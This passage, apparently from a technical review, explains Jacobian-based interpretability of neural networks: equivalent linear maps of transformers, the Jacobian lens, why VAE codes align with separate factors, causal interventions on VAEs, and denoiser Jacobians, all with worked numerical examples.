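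Freezing the attention weights turns each head into a fixed weighted average of values. In "the river bank", the attention weight from "bank" to "river" was 0.67, so the frozen head multiplies the value of "river" by 0.67 when computing its output for "bank". Once all the nonlinear parts are frozen, the encoder reduces to one matrix for each pair of input and output tokens, and these matrices together form the equivalent linear map.

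This map leaves out how the gates, weights and scales depend on the input. A change to the vector of "river" would also change its key. If that raised its score from 2 to 2.1, its attention weight would rise from 0.665 to 0.687, but the frozen map would still use 0.665.

Biases again add a constant, which can be large. BERT, a text encoder that Google introduced in 2018, has biases throughout. *How to Dissect a Muppet* (Mickus, Paperno and Constant, 2022) writes each of BERT's output vectors as a sum of terms, which matched the real vectors to within 10⁻⁷. One term collects the means that layer normalisation subtracts and all the biases except those inside the feed-forward nonlinearity. This term accounts for up to 23% of the final vector, by a measure based on dot products.

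### The first-order approximation

For GELU at x = 1, the Jacobian is a single slope, 1.08. Of this, 0.84 comes from the gate and another 0.24 from the fact that the gate itself opens further as x rises. Multiplying the slope by the input gives 1.08, which isn't the output. The first-order approximation therefore needs a constant even when the network has no biases:

f(x) ≈ f(x₀) + J(x − x₀) = Jx + b, where b = f(x₀) − Jx₀

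For GELU at 1, the constant is 0.84 − 1.08 = −0.24.

An analyst needs the frozen map to divide a code into the parts that came from each input token, and the Jacobian to find out whether a small change to a picture would alter its code. The frozen map uses each GELU's gate, while the Jacobian uses its derivative, and the two can give different results. If x rises from 1 to 1.1, GELU's output rises to 0.951. The derivative gives an estimate of 0.950, while the frozen gate gives 0.925. At x = −1, the gate is 0.16 but the derivative is −0.08, because GELU is still falling slightly at that point.

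The Jacobian and the frozen map differ most for normalisation. Scaling a vector by a positive number leaves its normalised version unchanged, so the Jacobian multiplied by that vector is zero. The frozen map multiplied by the same vector gives the whole output.

### Multiplying layers and reading the gains

The map of several layers is the product of the individual layers' maps, taken in order. A layer with weights W contributes DW, where D is a diagonal matrix that holds the gates for an exact or frozen map and the slopes for a first-order approximation.

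*From Black-Box to White-Box* (Moon, 2025) works through a network with one input, two hidden layers of two neurons each and one output. At an input of 0.5, the Jacobian of the first layer is (0.740, −0.238), and multiplying it by the second layer's Jacobian gives (0.464, 0.073). Raising the input by 0.01 therefore raises the outputs of the second layer's two neurons by about 0.0046 and 0.0007.

Moon then combines how strongly the input affects each neuron with how strongly that neuron affects the output, so a neuron ranks highly only if both effects are large. When an input pushed activation functions into their flat regions, the largest combined effect shrank and other neurons ranked highest. The ranking at one input is therefore a poor guide to the ranking at another.

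Residual additions make the product easy to expand. A layer that adds its output Ax to its input x has the matrix I + A, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Two such layers give (I + A₂)(I + A₁) = I + A₁ + A₂ + A₂A₁. Applied to a vector, these terms give the original vector, what each layer computes directly from it, and what the second layer computes from the first layer's output. With several tokens, the product also sums over all the routes through intermediate tokens.

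The SVD then splits the matrix into pairs of input and output directions, each with a gain. Suppose the small ReLU encoder has a second code number with output weights (2, 2, −1). At (2, 1), its matrix has the rows (0, 2) and (4, 0), and the gains are 4 and 2. The pair with gain 4 connects x₁ to the second code number and contributes 4 × 2 = 8. The pair with gain 2 connects x₂ to the first code number and contributes 2 × 1 = 2, so the code is (2, 8). The contributions add up to the code, apart from any constant, when the map is exact or frozen, and to the change in the code when it is a first-order approximation. A pair with a large gain contributes nothing if the input has no component along its input direction.

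The stable rank, a common summary of the gains, is the sum of the squared gains divided by the largest squared gain. At (2, 1) it is 20/16 = 1.25, so one direction dominates. At (1, 2) the matrix has rows (−1, 3) and (3, 1), both gains are √10, and the stable rank is 2.

### Equivalent linear maps of language models

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) applies the freezing procedure to Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models. These are decoder-only transformers, which predict the next token from the last vector, so the results test the method and not any encoder. The procedure relies on the models' linear layers having no biases, so that one matrix per input token reproduces the output without an added constant.

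Golden multiplied the vector of each token in "The bridge out of Marin is the" by that token's matrix, summed the results and compared the sum with the output vector of Qwen 3 14B. The relative error was below 10⁻¹³, close to the limit of 64-bit arithmetic. The ordinary Jacobian, used in the same way, gave a result far from the output vector. Computing the matrices took about 20 seconds on one graphics processor, and a new sentence requires new matrices.

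Such a small error confirms that the software froze the right terms, but it's weak evidence that the matrix describes the model's computation, because many matrices turn a given input into a given output. In the small ReLU encoder, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.4) turn (2, 1) into 2, just as (0, 2) does. The matrix (0, 2) is more informative because it also gives the right output for all the neighbouring inputs. A transformer's equivalent linear map doesn't work for neighbouring inputs, and its entries depend partly on what the analyst chooses to freeze.

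The choice of what to freeze can matter a lot for SwiGLU, Llama's activation function. SwiGLU takes two weighted sums of the input, passes one through Swish(a) = a × sigmoid(a), and multiplies the result by the other. Suppose the two sums are x₁ and x₂, so the output at (1, 2) is Swish(1) × 2 = 1.46. Golden freezes the Swish factor, which gives the matrix (0, 0.73) and attributes the whole output to x₂. Freezing the sigmoid and x₂ instead gives (1.46, 0), which attributes all of it to x₁. Both matrices reproduce the output exactly, but the derivative is (1.86, 0.73), so the output responds to both inputs.

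Over 100 short phrases, the matrix for the first token had thousands of rows and columns but an average stable rank of only 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B, so its gain was concentrated almost entirely in one direction. Golden also matched the strongest directions to words in the vocabulary. When Llama 3.2 3B completed the bridge sentence with "most", the leading output directions corresponded to words such as "most" and "first". The leading input directions corresponded to "bridge", "Marin" and "is", but also to words with no clear connection to the sentence.

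Golden also found that in Llama 3.2 3B, the stable rank of the map from the input to a given layer falls steadily with depth, while the stable rank of the individual layers' maps has a large peak near the end of the network. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), reports the same decline for the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks, except for a slight rise in layer 3.

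Repeated multiplication can lower the stable rank even if no layer is narrower than the one before, so the decline need not reflect a gradual narrowing towards the predicted word. A layer with gains of 2 and 1 along fixed directions has a stable rank of 1.25. Ten such layers in a row have gains of 1,024 and 1, and a stable rank of almost exactly 1.

Golden warns that the matrix is valid only at the exact input used to compute it. The function curves so strongly that the matrix is extremely different a short distance away, so Golden describes these models as pointwise linear instead of piecewise linear. Golden also argues that this limitation matters less for language models, because they only receive the vectors of actual tokens and there is no obvious need to study the space between them. This argument is weaker for encoders of images and speech, whose inputs vary almost continuously.

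In a pilot experiment, Golden took a matrix from a middle layer of Qwen 3 8B during the phrase "The Golden Gate" and applied it to the token vectors of a different phrase. Golden then mixed the result into the model's activations, and the model continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. Golden takes this as evidence that the matrix captures meaning. However, a matrix with a stable rank near 1 turns almost any input into a multiple of the same output vector. If the steering matrices have such a low stable rank, the experiment mainly shows that this one vector represents the bridge.

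### One matrix for all inputs

A single matrix that approximates the encoder on every input would be more convenient than a separate matrix for each one. An analyst can estimate it by regression, which finds the matrix with the smallest squared error on a set of examples, or by averaging the Jacobians at those examples.

Regression and averaging the Jacobians can give different matrices. With (2, 1) and (1, 2) as the only examples, regression without a constant gives the small ReLU encoder the matrix (−1/3, 8/3), which produces the correct codes, 2 and 5. The average of the two Jacobians is (−0.5, 2.5), which produces 1.5 and 4.5. The encoder doesn't use either matrix at any input. For the new input (1, 3), the true code is 8, while the regression matrix gives 7.67 and the average Jacobian gives 7.

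Mickus and colleagues tested regression on BERT by running about 900,000 word pieces from European Parliament proceedings through the model and fitting a matrix to each feed-forward block. Depending on the layer, the linear fit left 30 to 60% of the variance in the block's output unexplained. A linear fit to a single ReLU leaves 27% unexplained if the inputs follow a bell curve centred on zero. So BERT makes substantial use of its nonlinear functions. Freezing the normalisation scales and attention weights reduces every part of BERT except the feed-forward blocks to a linear combination of vectors.

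A result from decoder-only models seems to contradict this. In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) collected the vectors before and after each layer, centred them and scaled each collection to a total squared length of 1. They then found the matrix A that best maps the first collection, X, to the second, Y. Their linearity score is 1 − ‖XA − Y‖², which equals 1 when A maps X exactly to Y. Every layer of every model they tested scored close to 1.

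Most of the high score comes from the residual addition. Suppose a layer adds to each old vector a new one a tenth as long, and no matrix can predict any of what it adds. A matrix that copies the old vector still scores 0.99. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that the layers' contributions are small. When they subtracted the old vector and measured only what the layer had added, the scores dropped considerably. The high score shows that each layer makes a small change, but that change may still be quite nonlinear, and small changes can add up over dozens of layers. In some layers of OPT-1.3B, most tokens fit the linear map well, but a few had very large errors. Razzhigaev and colleagues studied only decoders and caution that their findings may not apply to encoders.

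Both measurements concern variance, which may not reflect how much the network's performance depends on the nonlinear part. Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, measured performance directly in decoder-only models. Balogh replaced the feed-forward block in one layer at a time with a matrix and a constant fitted to 10,000 tokens, then measured the rise in perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely next tokens, so lower is better.

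In GPT-2 Large, the rise in perplexity ranged from 0.38% to 3.7%, depending on the layer. In Pythia-2.8B, replacing the block in any one of the middle layers from 7 to 15 raised perplexity by less than 4%, but replacing the block in the first layer raised it by 513%. In the smaller Pythia-160M, the rise ranged from 8.6% to 118%. The effect therefore depends on both the model and the layer, and one layer can be indispensable while its neighbours are nearly linear in effect.

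Balogh also trained a simple classifier to decide, token by token, whether to use the matrix or the original block. In GPT-2 it sent 25 to 56% of the tokens to the matrix with a loss of less than 1%. Whether a token needed the nonlinear block depended more on its context than on the word itself. A list of words that needed the block in one set of Wikipedia articles had almost no predictive value on other articles (a correlation of 0.04).

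In another experiment, Balogh replaced four blocks of GPT-2 Medium with fixed matrices and trained the rest of the model further, which improved perplexity by 10.2%. Further training without any replacement improved it by 14.8%, so the result doesn't show that the nonlinear blocks were harmful. A version that chose between matrix and block for each token did better than both, improving perplexity by 17.3%.

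A single matrix works better when it only has to cover a narrow set of inputs. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023), Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues studied how decoder-only models complete facts such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet". For each of 47 relations, such as the instrument a person plays, they took the first-order approximation of the map from the subject's vector in a middle layer to the final vector. They averaged the approximation's matrix and constant over eight examples and tested the result on new subjects. For 48% of the relations, it matched the model's answer for most subjects. For others, such as the chief executive of a company, it often failed even on facts the model completed correctly. It did better than a regression on eight examples, which are far too few to determine a matrix that large.

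The averaged matrix also underestimated how far the final vector moves, so Hernandez and colleagues multiplied it by a constant larger than 1. They traced this underestimate to layer normalisation, which removes changes in a vector's length.

Averaging Jacobians also discards interactions between inputs. If an encoder computes x₁x₂, its Jacobian is (x₂, x₁), which averages to zero when each input is +1 and −1 equally often. In simulated genetic data, Arcadia Science's group accurately recovered the separate effect of each gene variant by averaging a network's Jacobians over all test cases. To recover the interactions between pairs of variants, they had to average separately over the possible combinations for each pair.

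### The Jacobian lens

In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used averaged Jacobians to interpret the middle layers of language models. Their Jacobian lens takes the matrix of derivatives of a final-layer vector with respect to a middle-layer vector at the same or an earlier token, and averages it over many prompts, token positions and distances between the two tokens. To read a new activation, the analyst multiplies it by the average matrix, normalises the result and applies the model's output matrix, which converts a vector into a score for every word in the vocabulary. The analyst takes the highest-scoring words as the reading. Gurnee and colleagues reported that the lens identifies a small set of contents that the model can put into words and use flexibly, which they compared to the "global workspace" of some theories of consciousness.

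The lens shows which words the activation tends to promote. It doesn't reconstruct the final vector, because it leaves out the constant of the first-order approximation. Leaving out the constant is also why GELU's slope times its input gave 1.08 instead of 0.84.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, point out that an average Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians that went into it. Suppose that the Jacobian has the rows (4, 0) and (0, 0) on half of all prompts, and (0, 0) and (0, 4) on the other half. Each matrix has a single nonzero gain of 4, but their average has two gains of 2, as if the network always used both directions. Ostrow and colleagues prove more generally that if every Jacobian has the same steeply falling gains but in random directions, the gains of the average become equal as the number of samples grows. They also computed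 768 Jacobians for each of four language models, and the gains of the average differed visibly from those of the individual matrices.

Yan and colleagues had justified the lens as an approximate regression. By Stein's lemma, regression and the average Jacobian give the same matrix when the inputs are normally distributed. Ostrow and colleagues object that transformer activations are far from normally distributed, because a few are orders of magnitude larger than the rest.

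In their account, whether a direction survives the averaging depends on the lens's gain along it, which is the product of three quantities. The first is the average size of the effect that a nudge along the direction has on the final layer. The other two lie between 0 and 1 and measure how consistent the effect is across later tokens and across contexts. If an effect has an average size of 2 and both consistencies are 0.5, the gain is 0.5. If the effect reverses at every token, it cancels out, however large it is. The lens should therefore favour things that stay the same throughout a passage, such as its topic, over things that change with each word, such as grammatical role.

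In the four language models, all three quantities were highest for the lens's leading directions and declined steadily down the ranking. Ostrow and colleagues also trained small transformers on artificial sequences with three hidden variables, and the lens ranked these variables in the order the theory predicted. The theory's predictions of the exact values were less accurate. For a variable whose effect should have cancelled completely across contexts, the transformer's consistency was much higher than predicted.

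A direction can rank high in the lens and still make up little of the activation. Ostrow and colleagues prove that the leading direction can account for an arbitrarily small share of the activations' variance, which fits Gurnee and colleagues' finding that the lens's contents never accounted for more than 10% of the variance.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, show that a reading can work even when little of the whole vector survives. They gave the language model Qwen3.6-27B a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot and used the lens to carry an activation across 39 layers. At that distance, Jacobians from different prompts mostly cancel. The result had a cosine similarity of only 0.19 with the model's actual vector, and the lens's top word matched the model's final output just 2% of the time. "Italy" was still recoverable, although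 the word doesn't appear in the riddle.

In Ouro-2.6B, which runs the same 48 layers four times, Wang and Reid found that carrying an activation from one pass to the next gave a higher similarity, between 0.31 and 0.45, but lost "Italy". Overall similarity is therefore a poor test of the lens. They accept a reading only if it ranks the expected word well above chance and if changing the activation along that word's direction changes what the model does.

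## Why do the axes of a variational autoencoder's code line up with separate factors?

Jacobians can also help explain why training produces one code rather than another. The best-studied case is the variational autoencoder (VAE), whose encoder outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for each code number. In trained VAEs, single code numbers often track single properties of the input. The standard dSprites dataset, for example, contains 737,280 small black-and-white images that vary in shape, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. In a VAE trained on it, one code number may track size and another horizontal position. Researchers call these properties generative factors and call a code disentangled if each number tracks one factor.

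The training goal gives no obvious reason for this. For each picture x, the VAE minimises

½‖x − x̂‖² + β · ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − log σⱼ² − 1)

The first term is the reconstruction error, averaged over random draws of the code, and the second is the penalty for departing from the prior. An ordinary VAE has β = 1, and a version called the β-VAE uses a larger value. The formula has no term for size or position, and all the code numbers enter it in the same way.

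*Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2019) illustrates the puzzle with a code for faces that holds the angle of the head, the skin brightness and the hair length. Rotating this code turns its first number into a mixture of all three, such as 0.75 × angle + 0.25 × brightness + 0.61 × hair length. As in an ordinary autoencoder, the decoder can undo the rotation. The prior is a round bell curve, so rotation doesn't change it. Rolínek and colleagues proved that the objective doesn't change either, as long as the encoder can rotate its noise together with the code.

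A standard VAE encoder outputs one variance per code number, so the noise in one number is independent of the noise in the others. In a two-number code, the likely codes for a picture form an ellipse whose axes are parallel to the code's axes, and the encoder can't tilt it. Engineers probably chose this restriction to make the calculation easier, which is why "Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)" describes the resulting alignment as accidental.

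### What independent noise costs

The effect is easy to calculate for a linear decoder. Suppose two-pixel pictures come from x = Wz + noise, where the code z holds two independent numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise has variance 1 in each pixel. Increasing the first number brightens both pixels, and increasing the second brightens the left pixel and darkens the right one. The columns of W are (2.12, 2.12) and (0.71, −0.71), which are perpendicular and have lengths 3 and 1.

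Many codes could have produced a given picture, because of the noise. The exact distribution of these codes, called the true posterior, is a bell curve with precision matrix (the inverse of its covariance matrix)

P = I + WᵀW

The identity matrix I comes from the prior. WᵀW holds the dot products of W's columns and measures how precisely the picture determines the code. Here P is diagonal, with entries 10 and 2.

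The encoder has to approximate this bell curve with independent noise. If its means are right, the mismatch (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is

½ [Σⱼ (Pⱼⱼσⱼ² − log σⱼ² − 1) − log det P]

The best variances are σⱼ² = 1/Pⱼⱼ, which leaves

cost = ½ (Σⱼ log Pⱼⱼ − log det P)

With β = 1, the restriction adds exactly this much to the loss. For the decoder above, it adds ½ (log 10 + log 2 − log 20) = 0.

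Turning the code by 45 degrees changes the columns of W to (2, 1) and (1, 2), and P to the matrix with rows (6, 4) and (4, 6). The determinant of P is still 20, but the extra loss is now ½ (log 36 − log 20), or 0.29 nats (0.42 bits). The turned decoder generates exactly the same distribution of pictures and reconstructs them equally well from the mean codes. The extra loss comes entirely from the noise, with 0.13 nats in the reconstruction term and 0.16 in the penalty.

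In the turned code, raising one number and lowering the other has little effect on the picture, so the true posterior is a tilted ellipse. Each number has a variance of 0.3, and their correlation is −0.67. The encoder can't produce a tilted ellipse, so its best approximation is a circle with a variance of 0.17. An encoder that could output a full covariance matrix would incur no penalty at any angle.

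By Hadamard's inequality, the product of P's diagonal entries is never smaller than its determinant, and the two are equal only when P is diagonal. The penalty is therefore zero only when the columns of W are perpendicular. This fixes the axes if the columns have different lengths. If both had length 3, they would stay perpendicular under any rotation, and the objective would have the same value for every rotation.

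A linear VAE puts each principal component on its own axis, whereas an ordinary linear autoencoder finds only the subspace the components span. *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* (Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius, 2021) proved a version of this result for a simplified VAE objective.

### From a linear decoder to a deep one

For a nonlinear decoder, Rolínek and colleagues used the decoder's Jacobian J at each picture's mean code. Adding small noise ε to the code changes the reconstruction by about Jε. If the noise is independent across the code's axes, the average squared change is the sum over the axes of the noise variance times the squared length of the matching column of J.

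Trained VAEs also tend to divide their code numbers into two groups. Some carry almost pure noise and have no effect on the output, while the others have very small variances. For the second group, the noise-dependent part of the penalty is roughly −½ Σ log σⱼ², which penalizes their combined precision.

Rolínek and colleagues give an example in which the columns have squared lengths of 50 and 3. Suppose the budget requires the two noise variances to multiply to 0.0001. The error is smallest, at 0.245, when the variances are about 0.0024 for the first number and 0.041 for the second. Turning the code by 45 degrees changes the squared lengths to 30.5 and 22.5 and raises the smallest possible error to 0.524. The original code has a lower error because one number matters much more than the other, so the encoder can store the less important one less precisely.

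They proved that, with a fixed total budget, the decoder's Jacobian has perpendicular columns at every picture whenever the noise-induced error is at a minimum. The proof covers a simplified problem that minimises the logarithm of the error and lets the rotation and the noise variances vary freely at each picture. Real training changes network weights shared across all pictures, so the theorem describes a pressure on the decoder and doesn't guarantee perpendicular columns.

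Experiments support the explanation. Rolínek and colleagues trained a β-VAE whose encoder could output a full covariance matrix, which removes the restriction but keeps the rest of the objective. They measured how far the singular directions of the decoder's Jacobian were from the code's axes, with 0 meaning perfect alignment.

They also computed a disentanglement score based on the mutual information gap (MIG). For each factor, the MIG is the difference between the two highest amounts of information that individual code numbers carry about it, divided by the factor's entropy. The average over all factors is 1 if each factor is determined by a single code number and no other number carries information about it, and 0 if the two most informative numbers for each factor are equally informative.

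| Model trained on dSprites | Disentanglement score | Distance from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Ordinary VAE | 0.21 | 1.08 |
| β-VAE with full covariance | 0.12 | 1.73 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.09 | 1.62 |
| Random decoder | not reported | 1.86 |

Without the restriction, the β-VAE scored about as badly as an autoencoder with no noise. Even with it, the score was far from 1 and had a standard deviation of 0.15 across runs.

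Kumar and Poole (2020) found the same link between the noise and the Jacobian in *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs*. They point out that restricting the covariance in other ways would encourage other structures in the decoder, and would take less computation than constraining the Jacobian directly.

### When the axes match the real factors

Perpendicular columns need not correspond to the factors a person would name. Suppose two lamps light the two-pixel scene. The left lamp adds (2, 1) and the right lamp adds (1, 2). These are the columns of the turned decoder, so a code with one number per lamp gives a loss 0.29 nats higher than a code for the overall brightness and the left–right difference. Training will therefore favour the second code, even though the lamps are what vary in the scene.

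A VAE's success at separating factors in standard test images depends partly on the images. *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (Duan et al., 2019) notes that moving a shape usually changes more pixels than resizing it. Such differences help the VAE separate position from size. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins et al., 2018) linked the alignment between axes and factors to how much information the code can carry, and proposed raising that capacity gradually during training.

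Zietlow and colleagues tested this dependence by altering dSprites and 3DShapes, a collection of coloured scenes with six factors. They changed each image slightly to shift the local directions of greatest variance, but kept all the generative factors. The leading VAE-based methods then failed to disentangle the factors, while a non-VAE method that relies on how factors change over time did as well as before. The alignment therefore comes from the match between the VAE's bias and the variance in the data.

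Even perpendicular columns at every point don't guarantee separate factors. For example, a decoder could draw the tip of a clock hand from two code numbers, the hand's length and its angle. Lengthening the hand moves the tip outwards and turning it moves the tip sideways, so the columns are perpendicular. But turning a hand of length 2 moves the tip twice as far as turning a hand of length 1 by the same angle, so the effect of changing the angle depends on the length.

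*Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (Allen, 2026) rules out such cases with the second of its two conditions. The first is that the input directions of the Jacobian's singular value decomposition lie along the code's axes, which makes the Jacobian's columns perpendicular. The second is that the gain sᵢ along each axis depends only on that axis's own code number. The clock hand meets the first condition but not the second, because the gain along its angle axis is r, which is another code number.

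The axes line up with separate factors because of how the decoder spreads probability over the pictures it can produce. Where it stretches the code by a factor of 2, the density falls by half. If the code numbers are independent, with densities pᵢ(zᵢ), the density at the resulting picture is the product of pᵢ(zᵢ)/sᵢ(z), where sᵢ(z) is the decoder's gain along axis i. Each term describes an independent component only if its gain doesn't depend on the other code numbers. Allen proves that the two conditions are necessary and sufficient for disentanglement in this sense.

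The components can also be recovered, up to their order and sign, under further assumptions. The true generating process and the trained decoder must both meet the two conditions, they must produce the same distribution of pictures, and the curvature of the log-density must differ between the components' directions. This is consistent with the 2019 result by Locatello and colleagues that infinitely many sets of factors can generate statistically indistinguishable data, because Allen's conditions exclude the rotated alternatives.

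But what counts as a factor also depends on the definition. In the two-pixel example, the factors are overall brightness and left–right difference. Allen argues that the original coordinates don't matter in this linear case, because the data are the same whichever coordinates generated them. That is true of the distribution, but it doesn't help someone who wants a separate control for each lamp.

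Allen also derives an exact relation between the encoder's noise and the decoder. At the best covariance Σ for a picture x, with pixel noise of variance s²,

Σ⁻¹ = I + (1/βs²) · E[JᵀJ − (x − x̂)ᵀH]

where H holds the decoder's second derivatives and the average runs over the codes that the encoder assigns to x. For a linear decoder with β = 1 and unit noise, this reduces to P = I + WᵀW. When the noise is independent, Σ⁻¹ is diagonal, so the right-hand side has to be diagonal too.

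That doesn't require JᵀJ to be diagonal at every code. The average could be diagonal even if its individual terms are not, and the Jacobian and second-derivative terms could cancel. The relation also applies only to codes the encoder uses. Even if both terms are diagonal, Allen's second condition follows only to a first approximation. Allen suggests these gaps may explain why disentanglement varies so much between training runs.

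Under this relation, raising β is equivalent to assuming more noise in the pixels, so each picture gets a wider range of codes and the pressure acts over a larger region. Reconstructions become blurrier for the same reason. In Allen's experiments on dSprites, disentanglement broadly rose with β when the noise was independent, but showed no clear trend with full covariance matrices. Lowering β from 1 to 0.001 during training gave both sharp reconstructions and good disentanglement.

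Other researchers have tried to drop the requirement that factors be statistically independent. Hair length and gender, for example, are different properties of a face but are related. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, define factors as properties whose effects on the data are perpendicular. They prove that such factors are recoverable even when they depend on each other, if every combination of values is possible and varying factors together reveals nothing that varying them one at a time would miss. They describe this as a challenge to the claim that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. However, their definition excludes the two lamps, because the lamps' effects overlap. According to *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (2026), what perpendicular Jacobians can identify is still not fully understood.

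A code number's meaning may also change from one region of the data to another. Galperin and Köthe (2025), in *Analyzing Generative Models by Manifold Entropic Metrics*, show this with data shaped like two crescents. In one of their models, the two code numbers have perpendicular effects everywhere, but the first runs along one crescent and the second along the other. Galperin and Köthe therefore measure separately how much the effects of different code numbers overlap and how consistently a few numbers carry the important variation.

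### Interventions on trained VAEs

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*, intervened on trained VAEs at four levels:

- They changed one factor in the input picture and recorded how the code moved.
- They set one code number to a new value and recorded how the reconstruction changed.
- They applied activation patching to individual neurons.
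- They estimated how much of a factor's effect passes through each encoder layer, which is called causal mediation analysis.

The second intervention gives their main measure, causal effect strength:

CES(i) = E‖D(z) − D(z̃ᵢ)‖²

Here D is the decoder, z is a picture's code, and z̃ᵢ is the same code with its i-th number replaced by a value from −3 to 3. The average is over pictures.

Roy and colleagues trained six types of VAE on five image collections, with three random seeds each. They scored disentanglement mainly with DCI, which is high when each number in the code helps predict only one factor. On dSprites, switching from an ordinary VAE to a β-VAE with β = 4 raised DCI from 0.10 to 0.31 and lowered the average causal effect strength from 8.2 to 5.0. On 3DShapes, the same switch raised DCI from 0.67 to 0.81 and lowered the strength from 22.8 to 18.8.

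The evidence for the consistent trade-off they describe is mixed. The correlation between the two measures was −0.95 on dSprites and −0.98 on 3DShapes, each based on no more than five model averages. On photographs of faces and on a small collection of toy photographs, the correlations were positive but not significant. On the fifth collection, DCI was infinite for several models.

Which model ranks first also depends on the disentanglement measure. On 3DShapes, a VAE with a penalty on correlated code numbers scored highest on DCI (0.87, against 0.81 for the β-VAE), while the β-VAE scored highest on MIG (0.17, against 0.09).

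The linear example suggests that alignment itself doesn't cause the loss of strength. If each code number has variance 1 and the replacement values are evenly spread, the causal effect strength is four times the squared length of the matching column. The strengths are 36 and 4 for the aligned code and 20 and 20 for the turned one, so both average 20. The drop in the β-VAE more likely comes from its heavier penalty, which pushes some code numbers towards pure noise. Roy and colleagues give a similar explanation.

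The measure also has trouble with discrete codes. A VQ-VAE replaces each code vector with the nearest entry in a learned list, here of 512 entries, so a small change to the vector may have no effect. Its average strength was 9.4 on 3DShapes but only 0.17 on dSprites, where it still had the lowest reconstruction error of the six types. A low reading therefore doesn't show that a discrete code is unused. Roy and colleagues suggest swapping list entries instead.

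A follow-up paper, *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026), trained five types of VAE on dSprites and four tabular datasets, such as census and credit records. It also corrected a flaw in the original measure. If a code number has a standard deviation of only 0.1, setting it to 3 puts it 30 standard deviations from its usual value, where the decoder's output may be meaningless. The new version scales the replacement values to each number's spread.

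On the census data, the β-VAE's causal effect strength was 0.0003, compared with 0.078 for an ordinary VAE, and its reconstruction error was twice as high, so its code had almost no effect on the output. On dSprites, the β-VAE's strength was 79% of the ordinary VAE's, and its error was only 6% higher. Across all 75 models, causal effect strength correlated at −0.89 with reconstruction error. The measure therefore largely reflects how well a model reconstructs its input, although Roy and colleagues also found differences between models with similar errors.

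### Evidence about the encoder

Causal effect strength describes the decoder, since the intervention happens after encoding. The orthogonality argument is also about the decoder's Jacobian, but it has a direct consequence for the encoder if reconstruction is accurate. In the two-pixel example, the best encoder is P⁻¹Wᵀ. For the aligned code, it computes 0.21(x₁ + x₂) and 0.35(x₁ − x₂), which are also perpendicular directions in the input. For a code with one number per lamp, it would compute 0.4x₁ − 0.1x₂ and 0.4x₂ − 0.1x₁, subtracting some of the light each lamp casts on the other pixel.

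The final linear layer of a deep encoder can rotate the code in any way, so the earlier layers do not need to separate the factors. Two of Roy and colleagues' measurements on images seem to fit this. Modularity, which is high when changes to different factors produce uncorrelated responses in a layer, was close to zero in the convolutional layers and appeared mainly in the layer that outputs the means. In the mediation analysis, each convolutional layer gave nearly the same result for every factor. They conclude that the factors separate in the final linear step.

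Their modularity results provide only weak support, though. The β-VAE had a higher DCI than the ordinary VAE on both dSprites and 3DShapes, but a lower modularity in the means (0.001 against 0.132 on dSprites, and 0.220 against 0.464 on 3DShapes). According to the follow-up's abstract, modularity is about 50% lower on tabular data than on images, but the averages in the text are 0.092 and 0.125, a difference of about a quarter. The comparison also uses only one image collection.

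The mediation results are even harder to interpret. For the shape factor in dSprites, the β-VAE's three convolutional layers scored 0.139, 0.120 and 0.001. Roy and colleagues take this to mean that the third layer only refines what the first two have extracted. But the layers form a single chain, so all the information about shape in the code must pass through the third layer.

The follow-up had this problem because its encoders were chains of fully connected layers. Freezing any one layer blocked nearly all of the effect of a change to the input, so every layer scored close to 1 for every group of inputs and every dataset. Roy and colleagues recommend testing encoders with skip connections or attention, where information can take more than one route and the layers' scores can differ.

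## What do the derivatives of an autoencoder reveal about what it has stored?

The orthogonality argument for VAEs depends on the decoder's derivatives. Researchers also differentiate the whole network's output picture with respect to its input picture. These derivatives show which changes to the input persist in the output, and in some networks they help recover the training pictures from the weights alone. But by the chain rule, the matrix of these derivatives, the autoencoder's Jacobian, is the decoder's Jacobian multiplied by the encoder's, and, as with linear autoencoders, the product doesn't determine either factor.

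### The weights behind a denoised pixel

Much of this work uses denoisers, which are networks trained to remove random noise from pictures. In *Robust and Interpretable Blind Image Denoising via Bias-Free Convolutional Neural Networks*, Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019) removed all additive constants from several ReLU denoisers. The output then equals the Jacobian times the input, and each row of the Jacobian holds the weights that combine the input pixels into one output pixel.

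Suppose each pixel in the earlier two-pixel pictures, which have a variance of 9 along (1, 1) and 1 along (1, −1), also carries noise with variance 1. The best linear denoiser multiplies the component along (1, 1) by 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9 and the component along (1, −1) by 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. Its matrix has the rows (0.7, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.7), so it turns the noisy picture (4, 2) into (3.2, 2.2). If the noise variance rises to 9, the factors fall to 0.5 and 0.1, and the rows become (0.3, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3). The neighbouring pixel then supplies 40% of the total weight instead of 22%.

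Mohan and colleagues' networks behaved similarly on photographs. As the noise increased, the weights for each output pixel spread over a larger area. The weights also adapted to the content of the picture, unlike those of a fixed filter, averaging over uniform regions without blurring across edges.

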